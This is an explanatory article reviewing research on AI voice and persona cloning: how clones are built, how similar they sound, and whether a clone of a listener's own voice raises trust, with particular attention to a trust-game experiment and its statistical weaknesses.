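# Trust in AI systems that imitate speech, and the risks of voice and persona cloning

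## Kinds of imitation and how a voice is copied

Generative AI systems can imitate particular people. Some speak with a voice clone, which is synthetic speech built to sound like one real person. Others write as that person would, or shift their writing towards the reader's own habits. People who have lost their speech can use a clone to talk in something like their old voice, and companies hope that a personal touch will make automated assistants more agreeable. Fraudsters use the same technology to pose as relatives and managers. Studies conflict on whether imitation makes people believe a system more.

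*Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) reports an experiment in which volunteers call a toll-free number and read a consent statement aloud. A server records the statement and, for volunteers randomly assigned to the cloning condition, uses the recording to clone their voice. Each volunteer then goes to a web page for a trust game, in which a player risks money on another player's promise or goodwill. The other player is a program. Before the volunteer decides whether to play or stay out, the program delivers a short message, which volunteers in the cloning condition hear in their own cloned voice. The message is usually a promise to roll a die that leaves both sides with money five times out of six.

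### Whose voice and whose writing

Nothing in that call suggests to the volunteer that a friend or a bank is on the line. Any trust the clone wins comes from its resemblance to the volunteer. A caller who pretends to be someone's daughter may use the same software, but the deception is different because the listener already trusts the daughter and the clone only has to pass for her.

The same two kinds of imitation occur in text. A chatbot can pick up the reader's habits of phrasing. Researchers often measure this with language style matching (LSM), a score of how closely two people match in their rates of function words such as "the" and "but". Developers can also build a persona clone, a text or voice system made to write, speak and answer as one particular person.

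| | Imitates the listener or reader | Imitates someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Own-voice clone (a voice clone of the listener, played back to that listener) | Known-voice clone (a voice clone of someone the listener knows, personally or from the media) |
| Text | Writing adapted to the reader's style | Persona clone |
| Why people might believe it | Resemblance to oneself | Mistaken identity |

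A voice that resembles the listener's own could gain their trust even if they know a machine is talking. The usual explanation is similarity-attraction, the hypothesis that people like and trust those who resemble them. The effect may not require a clone. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025) used only recordings of real strangers, some of whom happened to sound like the listener. Researchers call a voice self-similar if it resembles the listener's own without being a copy of it.

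An impersonator relies on trust that someone else has earned, and the deception should fail once the listener finds out who is really calling. Calling the real daughter back exposes a fake one, but it does nothing about an honest sales assistant that sounds like the customer. Evidence that people trust voices similar to their own is therefore of little use in predicting how often a cloned relative will succeed, and the reverse is also true.

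A listener may also recognise a cloned voice while knowing that its owner is not speaking. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) tested whether an animated character with a cloned voice would inherit the speaker's perceived personality. They used the voice of a lecturer whom 17 students knew and, in a second study, that of an online creator whom 65 participants followed. The speaker's perceived personality mostly did not transfer. Participants in the second study often recognised the voice, but it did not reliably bring their ratings of trust in the character closer to their ratings of the real person than an unknown voice did. The samples were small and the character's stiff face distracted people, but the result suggests that a known voice has much less influence when listeners don't believe its owner is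 speaking.

### Four things that studies call trust

Researchers can test whether a voice sounds trustworthy, human, or like a particular person, or whether listeners comply with requests made in it. Headlines tend to conflate these four questions.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) had fifty listeners hear 40 human voices and a clone of each, and rate how trustworthy every voice sounded from 0 to 100. The experimenters then told the listeners that some voices were synthetic and asked them to rate how real each one sounded and sort the voices into human and AI-generated. Clones could sound as real as the recordings. The comparison may have slightly favored the clones, because the team had removed breaths and hesitations from both the human and the synthetic speech.

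A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips of 100 public figures to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, 41% of responses were "different". For two real recordings of one speaker, made on different occasions, the figure was 31%, since people do not sound the same from one interview to the next. Cloning therefore raised the share of "different" responses by about ten percentage points. Listeners did not correctly name the speaker in nearly four-fifths of all trials, so these results apply better to strangers than to people who know the voice well, such as a spouse.

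Compliance means doing what a caller or sender asks, as opposed to rating them trustworthy. A listener can rate a voice 80 out of 100 for trustworthiness and still hang up when it asks for a password. Of the studies so far, Schanke and colleagues come closest to measuring compliance, because their volunteers had to opt in to a game with money at stake. They also told some volunteers beforehand that the partner was an AI. A volunteer who opts in after hearing that has complied with a voice without believing it is human. However, making a small wager on a partner in a laboratory game is very different from making a bank transfer.

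### From a recording to a voice

The telephone experiment used a design from Google, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. It combines three neural networks. Newer systems have changed the design, but these three parts still make the process easy to follow.

First, a *speaker encoder* takes a few seconds of someone's speech as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. From this it computes a speaker embedding, or voiceprint, which is a list of numbers (256 in this design) that represents how the speaker sounds. Google trained the encoder on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, rewarding it for producing nearly the same list for two clips of one person and clearly different lists for clips of two people. Words and background noise change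 from clip to clip, so they don't help with this task, and the numbers come to reflect what stays constant in a voice.

The *synthesizer* takes the embedding and the text to speak, given as a sequence of speech sounds. It attaches the same 256 numbers at every step of the text and predicts a new spectrogram for a sentence the speaker may never have said. The *vocoder* then turns this spectrogram into an audible waveform. The vocoder never receives the embedding, so the spectrogram must already contain whatever is particular to the speaker.

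The team's main advance was to train the three networks separately. A synthesizer needs clean recordings with exact transcripts, which are expensive, but an encoder can learn from thousands of people recorded on poor microphones, without transcripts. When the team replaced an encoder trained on 1,200 speakers with a larger one trained on 18,000, listeners' ratings of how closely clones matched new speakers rose from 2.2 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Two real recordings of the same person scored 4.3.

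The design did not carry over speakers' accents, and it also lost some of their characteristic melody and rhythm. Volunteers in the trust game therefore probably heard a voice with roughly their own pitch and timbre (the tone colour that distinguishes two voices on the same note) but not quite their own accent.

### Measuring how alike two voices are

Because an embedding is a list of numbers, researchers can compare two voices by arithmetic. The standard measure is cosine similarity, a score from −1 to 1 for how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

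cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two embeddings and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the embeddings' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, each length is 5, and the score is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the score is 0. Real embeddings have a couple of hundred entries, but the calculation is the same.

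A cloned voice's similarity score, such as 0.8, means little unless we know which encoder produced it. *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared clones of standard Mandarin speakers with the original recordings using five encoders. On the same audio, one encoder gave an average similarity of about 0.58 and another about 0.94.

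The score also doesn't match human judgments of similarity very well. Jaggy and colleagues asked 94 German listeners to rate how alike pairs of male voices were, and the typical listener's ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.37 with cosine similarity. Tang and Groh compared eleven speech models with their own listeners' judgments, and the best model explained 61% of the variation that any model could have explained. An encoder with a 12% error rate at telling speakers apart agreed with the listeners as well as encoders with error rates under 2%, so among these models, better speaker identification had stopped bringing closer agreement with people.

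### What current systems do differently

The 2018 design was already "zero-shot", meaning it could copy a voice absent from its training data without further training. Since then, the way the recording enters the system has changed. Most newer systems use a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a stream of discrete codes. A language model can then predict the next code, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to VALL-E, a 2023 system that needed about three seconds of reference audio. VALL-E treats the recording as the start of an utterance and continues it in the same voice, which requires a transcript of the recording. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes other systems that place the audio before the text and need no transcript.

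A raw recording holds more than an embedding does, including the speaker's delivery and the hiss of the room. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts either form. Embeddings, the older method, scored 81.2 on similarity, against 69.8 for raw audio, on a cosine scale with a maximum of 100. Most of the gap came from untidy everyday recordings.

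In the same report, real recordings of the same speaker scored only 73.8 against each other, lower than the clone did. This pattern recurs across the field, and Chen and colleagues report 0.81 for their clones and 0.73 for humans. Clones can score higher because a clone copies one recording, including that day's mood and microphone, while a second real recording differs in both. The higher scores therefore don't show that clones resemble a speaker more closely than the speaker's own voice does. An early version of ZONOS3-Mini scored 58 against the clip it had copied and only 52 against another clip of the same speaker. The advantage also depends on the material. On everyday recordings, real speech scored 79.3, higher than any of the systems that Clark and colleagues compared.

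Live conversation is the other large change. The simple way to build a talking clone is to chain speech recognition, a language model and a voice synthesizer, but this adds delay and loses the user's tone of voice when it converts speech to text. Chroma takes in speech and produces speech directly, generating a second of audio in 0.43 seconds. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also listens while it speaks. It starts from a short voice sample and a written description of a role. In tests it answered about 0.07 seconds after the user stopped talking, compared with 1.3 seconds for Google's Gemini. NVIDIA trained it mainly on customer-service roles and did not aim to imitate particular people, but a spoken persona clone would need the same two inputs.

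Imitating a voice no longer requires a data centre. ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a phone and starts producing speech in under 0.8 seconds.

### How much audio a clone needs

In 2026, a few seconds of recorded speech are enough to make a recognisable copy of a voice, and most systems gain little from more than half a minute. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated similarity at 3.87 out of 5 with two seconds of audio, 4.02 with six and 4.03 with eight. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that similarity levels off at four seconds and drops sharply below two. In 2018, Jia and colleagues saw it level off at three to five seconds. The minimum has therefore barely changed in eight years, though the quality of the copies has improved.

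Longer recordings improve the results of some systems but make others fail. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, scored 0.56 for voice similarity with a five-second recording and about 0.65 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a minute of audio, it got nearly half the characters of the text wrong. Background noise 12 decibels below the speech also made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words.

Laboratory studies often use more audio than these minimums. Yang and colleagues gave each system about 20 seconds per speaker, and Lavan and colleagues used around four minutes. Their findings may not apply to a clone made from a voicemail greeting.

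### What clones still get wrong

Accent is the best-documented weakness. *Singlish, Can or Not?* (2026) found that two widely used systems kept the timbre of Singaporean speakers but flattened their accent. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) had Scottish and Australian listeners judge clones of speakers from their own region. On a five-point scale for accent, two leading systems scored between 2.0 and 2.5 for the Scottish voices and around 3 for the Australian ones. The study had only four speakers, so it is weak evidence for ranking the accents. The more useful finding is that embedding scores had almost no correlation with the listeners' ratings, and in places the correlation was slightly negative.

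Yang and colleagues found something similar in Mandarin. Listeners judged clones of heavily accented speakers to be less faithful than clones of standard speakers, but the difference in embedding distance disappeared after the team adjusted for each speaker's natural variation. The clones were also easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speech. Most likely, the systems shift speech towards the standard variety, which makes a clone clearer but less like the original speaker.

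Cloning a voice into another language causes the opposite error. For example, when a system makes a Korean speaker talk English, the accent of the reference recording carries over. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) reports that removing the accent usually makes the voice sound less like the speaker. Adding an accent on purpose is no easier. Clark and colleagues trained add-ons for 14 accents. With the add-ons at full strength, a classifier recognised the intended accent in 39% of clips, up from 13%, but the rate of wrong words rose from under 4% to 14%.

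Timing goes wrong mostly in conversation. People pause in the middle of a thought, and a machine has to guess whether they have finished. In tests on pauses from real conversations, the experimental version of PersonaPlex started talking over the user 66% of the time. NVIDIA's released version, which had further training on real telephone conversations, did so 43% of the time, and Gemini did so 31% of the time. Training data is part of the problem. *ConversationalVoice* (2026) notes that scripted dialogue can lose the timing of real conversation.

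A voiceprint carries little information about emotion because it is trained to leave out whatever changes from one clip to the next. ZONOS3-Mini adds emotion through separate controls that shift the model's internal activity along axes such as arousal and loudness. Its developers check each setting voice by voice and switch off the ones that fail.

How much this matters depends on who is listening. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) points out that evaluations usually ask people to score strangers' voices, for which they have no baseline. People who know a voice can compare a clone with it. In a 2026 study cited by Zhong and colleagues, Sanchez and colleagues found that speakers could tell real recordings of themselves from clones 87% of the time, and that accent and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) gave the clones away.

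## Voices that resemble the listener's own

Psychologists have studied similarity-attraction since the 1960s, first in people's attitudes and later in their faces, backgrounds and voices. Speech-interface researchers took it up around 2000. Nass and Lee (2001), as summarised by Schanke and colleagues, found that people preferred a computer voice when its manner suggested a personality like their own. In *Similarity is more important than expertise*, Dahlbäck and colleagues (2007) found that people trusted systems with an accent like theirs.

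Both teams matched voices to listeners on traits that millions of people share, such as an outgoing manner or an accent, and neither copied anyone's voice. A clone of the listener's own voice matches that one person in far more detail. Psychologists disagree about why resemblance increases trust, and whether the older findings apply to clones depends on the answer.

### Rival explanations

Jaggy and colleagues review several explanations. According to *implicit egotism*, people think well of themselves and extend some of that goodwill to whatever reminds them of themselves. Other psychologists think listeners draw conclusions from a superficial likeness. For example, someone may assume that an adviser who sounds like them also shares their preferences, and so give the advice more weight.

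Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself. In voice experiments, the word usually means the listener's sense that the speaker is like them. One evolutionary explanation is that relatives tend to resemble each other, so a habit of helping similar people would mostly have helped kin. Schanke and colleagues prefer the explanation that people learn to expect a pleasant exchange when they hear a similar voice, because conversations with similar people tend to go smoothly.

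Familiarity alone may also explain why people would trust a voice like their own. People find familiar sights and sounds easier to process, and they may take that ease as a sign of safety.

These explanations make different predictions. If familiarity explains the trust, listeners should also trust an average-sounding voice, and should trust a relative's voice about as much as their own. Implicit egotism gives the listener's own voice a special advantage, and could work without the listener noticing any likeness. Homophily requires at least a vague impression that the speaker is "someone like me", which researchers could detect by asking. Kuch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people like a robot more when its voice resembles theirs, whether or not they notice the resemblance. That counts against any explanation that requires conscious recognition, although people can like a robot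 without trusting it with money.

### The trust game

Schanke and colleagues adapted a game that the economists Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) designed to study how communication affects trust. Reviewing the team's later paper in 2024 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Eyal Zamir describes the payoffs. A volunteer who stays out keeps $1.25. If the volunteer opts in, the partner can take $3.50 and leave the volunteer nothing, or roll a die. A partner who rolls gets $2.50, and the volunteer gets $3.50 unless the die shows a one, in which case the volunteer gets nothing.

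Let p be the volunteer's estimate of the chance that the partner will roll. Opting in is then worth p × 5/6 × $3.50 on average, or about $2.92 × p, which is more than $1.25 whenever p is above 0.43. Someone who doesn't mind a gamble should therefore opt in even if they think the partner is slightly more likely to cheat than to roll. Opting in required little trust, and 75.4% of all volunteers did it. It was the right choice because the program always rolled.

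The team recruited 1,118 people in the United States and Canada and randomly divided them into seven groups. Some received no message from their partner. The others received a message that a player in the original experiments had written. It came as text, in a default male computer voice, or in a clone of the recipient's own voice.

| Message from the partner | Not told that the partner is an AI | Told that the partner is an AI |
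|---|---|---|
| None | 331 people | 236 people |
| Text | 109 | no such group |
| Default male voice | 108 | 107 |
| Own-voice clone | 112 | 115 |

The groups without a message are larger because generating too much speech at once would have overloaded the servers.

Volunteers who heard a clone of their own voice and knew that their partner was an AI opted in most often, at 89.5%. This rate was significantly higher than in either group without a message or either group with the default voice. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, the difference from the default-voice groups was significant only at the 10% level.

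The intercept in the 2022 conference paper's regression table (the baseline used to calculate each group's rate) is probably a misprint. As printed, it implies that only about 53% of the people who heard a clone opted in, which is hardly compatible with the 89.5% rate in half of that group. If the other coefficients are right, the overall rate of 75.4% implies that roughly 86% opted in after hearing a clone, 83% after reading a text, 79% after hearing the default voice and 68% after no message. These reconstructed figures agree with the paper's significance tests. They suggest that most of the gain came from receiving any message, and that the choice of voice made a difference of several percentage points.

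A message in a clone of the listener's own voice did not do measurably better than the same kind of message in writing. Of the comparisons, this is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that clones build trust. The clone may not have attracted anyone, but may have put off fewer people than an artificial-sounding voice would.

Another problem is that the default voice was male, while over two-fifths of the volunteers were women. For these women, switching from the default voice to their clone changed the speaker's sex as well as how closely the voice resembled their own, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

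### Does the advantage come from resemblance?

The team ran a follow-up experiment to find out which features of the voice mattered. All 666 volunteers knew that their partner was an AI. About a third heard a clone of their own voice, about a third heard the default male voice, and the rest heard a synthetic voice based on a random speaker from a public collection of recordings.

The researchers then compared each volunteer's telephone recording with the voice that the volunteer heard on four measures: pitch, the balance of tone to noise, jitter (tiny irregularities in pitch) and shimmer (tiny irregularities in loudness). They combined the differences into a single score for vocal distance. As expected, clones were closer to the volunteer's voice than the other voices were. Volunteers were more likely to opt in when the distance was smaller. Schanke and colleagues conclude that clones win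 trust by creating a sense of homophily.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The team assigned voices at random but not distances, so something else that varies with distance could explain the link. For example, pitch is one of the four components of the distance measure, so a voice of the other sex automatically counts as more distant. A distance that software calculates from two recordings also doesn't show what the listener felt, and implicit egotism predicts the same pattern.

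The later paper, *Digital Lyrebirds*, appeared in *Management Science* and improves on the earlier design. According to Zamir, it compares the clone with a randomly chosen voice instead of a single male one, and independently varies whether volunteers believe they are playing an AI or another player. Volunteers again trusted the clone significantly more. This advantage no longer depends on the oddities of one default voice, but if the random voices were not matched to the volunteer's sex, part of it may still come from the clone sounding like the same sex rather than like the volunteer.

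*Digital Lyrebirds* also reports that the effect grew with the clarity and quality of the audio. The conference paper describes its clones as somewhat rough, because they were made from poor telephone recordings. Current systems make much better copies, so the experiments may understate the effect an own-voice clone could have today, unless closer copies disturb people.

### Telling people that the partner is a machine

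Disclosure had no detectable effect in the trust game. In the conference version, about 75% of volunteers opted in whether or not they knew their partner was an AI. *Digital Lyrebirds* likewise reports no evidence that disclosure weakens a clone's effect. This would be expected if the clone works through resemblance.

The result conflicts with an earlier field experiment. According to Schanke and colleagues, Luo and colleagues (2019) had a voice bot call a Chinese lender's customers and offer to renew their loans. Revealing that the caller was a bot reduced renewals by 79.7%.

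Schanke and colleagues suggest that the synthetic voices in their experiment were so rough that volunteers recognised a machine anyway and therefore learned nothing new from the disclosure. The settings also differ, since people on a sales call may resent a bot for wasting their time, while volunteers in an online experiment have already agreed to take part. If rough voices explain the result, disclosure could matter more now that synthetic speech sounds human.

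The first experiment had about 110 people in each clone group, so it could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points between the groups.

A more basic gap, Zamir points out, is that the volunteers learned their partner was a bot but not that it was imitating them. A message such as "this voice is a copy of yours, made from the recording you gave us five minutes ago" might produce a very different reaction. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that a general notice about AI does not cancel the advantage of an own-voice clone. They don't show that people would accept the imitation if they knew about it.

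### Resemblance between real voices

Synthetic speech complicates all of these comparisons, because sounding artificial can raise or lower trust in a voice. Jaggy and colleagues avoided this problem by using only recordings of real people. In their fifth and final experiment, German volunteers first recorded samples of their own voices. The team computed a voiceprint for each volunteer and picked 100 speakers of the same sex, whose voices ranged from very different from the volunteer's to quite similar. Each volunteer then heard up to five seconds of each speaker and rated how likable and trustworthy the speaker sounded.

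For each of the 93 listeners who remained after exclusions, the team calculated how strongly a voice's similarity to the listener's own correlated with how trustworthy and likable the listener found it. The median correlation was 0.16 for trustworthiness and 0.15 for likability. For trustworthiness, the middle half of the listeners fell between 0.06 and 0.25, so the link was weak but positive for most listeners.

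A correlation of 0.16 means that, given two of the 100 voices picked at random, a listener would trust the one more like their own about 55% of the time. If resemblance made no difference, the figure would be 50%. Resemblance accounts for under 3% of the variation in how a typical listener ranked the voices.

The paper also reports much larger numbers, which are easy to misread. The team's statistical model explained 19% of the variation in trust ratings, but that figure includes variation that arises because some people rate everyone higher than others do. When the researchers sorted the voices into ten bands of similarity and averaged the ratings in each band, the model explained 95.5% of the variation. Averaging removes nearly all of the disagreement between individual ratings, so this figure shows only that the average trend is very regular. The trend itself is modest, with average trust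 rising by roughly a tenth of the scale from the least similar band to the most similar.

Most of that rise came among the most similar voices. A clone of the listener's voice should resemble it more than any stranger's voice does, so its effect could be larger than these averages. But this extrapolates beyond the voices the team tested, and no listener heard their own voice.

In another of the team's experiments, 90 people rated how much various speakers sounded like them, and the median correlation between these ratings and the voiceprint scores was only 0.11. The correlation between voiceprint scores and trust was slightly higher, at 0.16, but the two experiments had different participants, so the small gap means little by itself. Still, it is hard to argue that listeners trusted these voices because they noticed a resemblance.

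Resemblance may influence people without their awareness, which would be consistent with implicit egotism. The voiceprints may instead reflect something else that listeners value in others, such as a shared accent or a similar age. The experiment cannot rule this out because the recordings came from public collections and varied in content and sound quality.

A general liking for typical voices doesn't explain the results of the fifth experiment. A typical voice is fairly close to most listeners' own, so a preference for typical voices could look like a preference for similar ones. The fourth experiment tested this possibility by having 98 people rate 100 male voices that ranged from typical to unusual. Typicality had no effect on likability, and its median correlation with trustworthiness was just 0.04. These findings also weaken the familiarity explanation somewhat.

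### Shark Tank and Kickstarter

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, and her co-authors looked for the effect in decisions about real money. Their paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research* begins with *Shark Tank*, a television show on which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for funding. They found that entrepreneurs were more persuasive when the timbre of their voices was similar to that of the investors' voices.

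The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* describes the material as more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons. The show had far fewer pitches than that, roughly 1,200 at about four per episode. The figure most likely counts pairs of an entrepreneur and an investor, since a panel of five investors would make over 6,000 pairs. Pairs from the same pitch are not independent, so 7,000 of them hold less information than 7,000 separate pitches would.

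The more serious problem is that the entrepreneurs spoke in their own voices rather than in voices assigned to them. Two people who sound alike may also come from the same region, belong to the same generation or have had a similar education, and an investor may respond to any of these. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun says that similarity in timbre still mattered after the team controlled for gender and pitch, but those controls don't rule out most of the other explanations.

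The team also studied Kickstarter, a website where members of the public fund projects. The researchers had recordings of the people asking for money but not of the people giving it, so they measured how close each voice was to the average voice, on the theory that an average voice resembles more of the audience. Hyun's 2023 dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, contains an earlier version of this work covering 2,791 campaigns. Campaigns with a more average voice raised more money and were more likely to succeed. The university's article describes a gain of "hundreds of dollars per contributor" as an increase in the success rate, but a success rate is not an amount of money, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

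This may be compatible with the finding that average voices gain almost nothing in trust, although the two seem to conflict. Jaggy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between trust and a voice's closeness to the listener's own. Suppose that a voice's closeness to the average has a correlation of 0.3 with its closeness to the listener's. Resemblance would then produce a correlation of only about 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.05 between closeness to the average and trust, which is near the 0.04 that Jaggy and colleagues measured. An effect of this size would be very hard to detect with 100 voices but perhaps detectable with almost 2,800. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but any plausible value leads to a similar conclusion.

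Audio quality could also explain Hyun's result. Hyun measured timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard set of numbers that summarise the shape of a sound's spectrum. Microphones, rooms and background music also change those numbers. A Kickstarter video with an "average" sound may just have competent audio, and people who take care over their audio may run better campaigns in other ways.

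The experiments are stronger evidence for this reason. The published paper reports four experiments in which participants listened to advertisements, and the dissertation describes five laboratory studies with human and AI-generated recommenders. People trusted a recommender more, and were more likely to accept the recommendation, when the voice was similar to their own. Hyun also found that measured similarity corresponded to the similarity listeners perceived, and that the two had similar effects. Jaggy and colleagues found the same correspondence, although it was weak when listeners compared a voice with their own.

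In the Kickstarter data, an average voice had a smaller advantage when Kickstarter's staff had endorsed the project. Hyun told Nautilus that resemblance matters most when people have no other way to judge what they hear. This was largely true in the trust game, where volunteers knew nothing about their partner beyond one short message. The sound of an assistant's voice should matter less to a customer who can check a price or read reviews.

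### Matching personality instead of sound

A recent test found weaker support for the effect of resemblance in personality, which Nass and Lee studied. In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) argue that older studies used voices with artificial settings, which may have exaggerated the personalities. They instead cloned the voices of four real people: the man and woman with the highest extraversion scores in an earlier study, and the man and woman with the lowest.

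The team had 146 students fill in a personality questionnaire, listen to two of these voices read a five-minute passage about job burnout, and rate each voice. If similarity-attraction held, extraverted students should have preferred the extraverted voices and introverted students the introverted ones. Students' extraversion had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how much they liked the extraverted voices. More extraverted students tended to like the introverted voices more (a correlation of 0.28), which is the reverse of similarity-attraction.

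The reversal deserves little weight, because Hackney and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis of 68 people and say it needs replication. They also found no attraction to similar personalities, which is more informative but has weaknesses too. The study used only one speaker for each combination of sex and personality, so a student who disliked an "introverted" voice may have disliked that particular speaker's voice rather than its introversion. Listeners in the earlier study also couldn't reliably tell which of the two male voices was more extraverted, so about half of the students may have heard no noticeable personality to match.

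In this experiment, the speaker's manner mattered more than whether it matched the listener's personality. On a five-point scale, students rated the extraverted woman's voice at 3.3 for likability and the introverted woman's at 2.8, regardless of their own personality. This undermines the habit of citing Nass and Lee as if their result settled the matter for modern voices. It doesn't contradict Schanke and colleagues or Jaggy and colleagues, because an extraverted listener and an extraverted speaker can have very different voices. The experiment also measured liking, not trust.

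### Clones that sound better than their owners

Cloning software may improve a voice, and any experiment with clones has to account for this. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, recorded 86 non-native speakers of English and cloned their voices with three popular systems. They had 177 native speakers in the United States rate the recordings and the clones without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, listeners gave the real voices an average of 2.4 for warmth and the clones 2.8. Listeners also said they would trust the clones' instructions more and be more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them.

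The listeners were strangers to the speakers, so resemblance to the listener's own voice played no part. The clones had lost much of the speakers' foreign accents and sounded somewhat like customer-service agents, and listeners apparently liked the result. Using longer recordings did not remove the effect, nor did lowering the expressiveness setting on one of the systems. The gain may be smaller for native speakers because they have less of an accent to lose.

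When an experiment compares a clone of the listener's voice with a human recording, researchers can mistake the effect of polished audio for similarity-attraction. This error is less likely in the follow-on trust game because both the clones and the random voices were synthetic. A better design would play each clone to the person it imitates and to a stranger. If the person trusts the clone more than the stranger does, audio quality cannot be the reason.

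NTT (2026), the Japanese telecommunications company, summarises a 14-day experiment by Mogi, Akahori and Yamashita. They gave 61 people a chatbot that spoke in a synthetic copy of the user's own voice, a family member's or a stranger's. People found the chatbot with their own voice more attractive, and over time they told it more personal things.

All three voices were synthetic, so polish alone is unlikely to explain the result. Familiarity doesn't explain it well either, because a relative's voice is also familiar. Implicit egotism fits better, but a simpler possibility is that people hold back from a voice that reminds them of their mother or brother. People may also confide in a chatbot without believing what it says. Someone might tell it a secret because, when it speaks in their own voice, they feel that nobody else is listening.

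### When the copy is nearly exact

Many people dislike recordings of their own voice. Speakers hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull, which makes their voices sound deeper, so even an accurate recording sounds wrong to them. It seems odd that they would trust a machine more for sounding like them, and Hyun acknowledges this tension in the Nautilus interview. None of the AI voices in her experiments sounded exactly like the participant, and she expects that a closer copy could become creepy, especially if customers learn that a company is matching their voices on purpose.

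Whether this happens depends partly on whether people recognise their own voice. *VoiceMorph* (Shimizu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cloned the voices of 21 people and blended each clone with the voice of a stranger of the same sex and similar age. The speaker embedding for each blend was (1 − α) × A + α × B, where A was the listener's embedding, B was the stranger's, and α ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Participants heard the blends in random order and rated how much each one sounded like their own voice, from 1 to 7.

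On average, the ratings fell below the midpoint of 4 once the stranger's voice made up 35% of the blend. More surprisingly, people gave their own clone only 4.4 even when it contained none of the stranger's voice, compared with 6.7 for real recordings of themselves, so they barely accepted the clone as their own voice. Participants mentioned intonation in particular, and some heard a British accent that they didn't have.

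The clones came from about ten seconds of speech, and an automatic quality measure rated them rougher than the strangers' voices at the other end of the scale. People would probably rate clones of their own voices higher if a better system made them. Even so, the result changes how one should interpret the trust game. The game's clones came from an older system and a telephone line, and many volunteers may not have realised they were hearing themselves. If so, the game tested a voice that resembled the listener's but wasn't recognisable, which is much less unsettling to hear.

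Shimizu and colleagues also interviewed their participants, and several described discomfort or self-consciousness. Some of this was the ordinary dislike of hearing one's own recorded voice. One participant said, "I think nobody really likes to hear their voice." The interviews do not show how much discomfort the cloning added, and the study did not measure trust.

Other research suggests that a clone's polish can make it less appealing to the person whose voice it copies. Rosi and colleagues (2025), cited by Shimizu and colleagues, found that strangers often prefer the clone of a voice to the original, while the speaker and the speaker's friends prefer the original. The smoother accent and warmer tone that please strangers sound wrong to people who know the voice. In a 2022 study by Okano and colleagues, also cited in *VoiceMorph*, people who liked their own voice wanted their avatar to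 use it unaltered, while people who disliked it preferred a version closer to their ideal.

Reactions are mixed even when people know about the clone and have a good reason to use it. *AI Twin* (2026) describes a system for practising spoken English that improves a learner's sentences and repeats them in a clone of the learner's voice. Some learners found the familiar voice relaxing. One noticed a gap between the clone and the voice in their head, and a few paid more attention to the voice than to the corrections. For an assistant meant to convey information, this distraction may be a bigger practical problem than creepiness.

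The evidence so far does not show a point at which more resemblance starts to reduce trust. In Jaggy and colleagues' data, trust rose fastest among the most similar voices, and *Digital Lyrebirds* found a larger effect with better audio. But the voices in the first study all belonged to strangers, and the second measured audio quality rather than similarity to the listener's voice. A company worried about disturbing its customers could also mix about a third of someone else's voice into each clone, so that few customers would recognise themselves. Running the trust game with a range of blends, from a stranger's voice to an exact copy of the listener's, would show whether trust falls as the voice approaches an exact copy and whether blends keep the full clone's advantage.

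## Cloned voices of real people: recognition and detection

Whether a clone of a familiar voice convinces a listener depends on what the listener remembers of the real person. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that passing as that person and passing as human are separate tests, and a clone can pass one and fail the other.

### What a familiar voice brings to mind

*A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) reviews how people recognise a speaker. On one influential account, listeners form an average of all the voices they have ever heard and remember each voice they know by how it differs from that average. When someone speaks, the listener compares that voice's differences from the average with those in memory, and recognises the speaker if one set is close enough. The match doesn't have to be exact, since nobody sounds the same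 when tired, angry or out of breath, so an imperfect clone may also be recognised as the person it copies.

A listener who recognizes a voice recalls the speaker's name and, according to Lavan and McGettigan, their face, facts about their life, shared memories and whether the listener likes them. From a stranger's voice, people can only guess at things like sex, age, accent and personality, and there is little evidence that their guesses about personality are right. A clone of a trusted friend therefore doesn't need to sound trustworthy, because the listener already trusts the friend and extends that trust to the clone.

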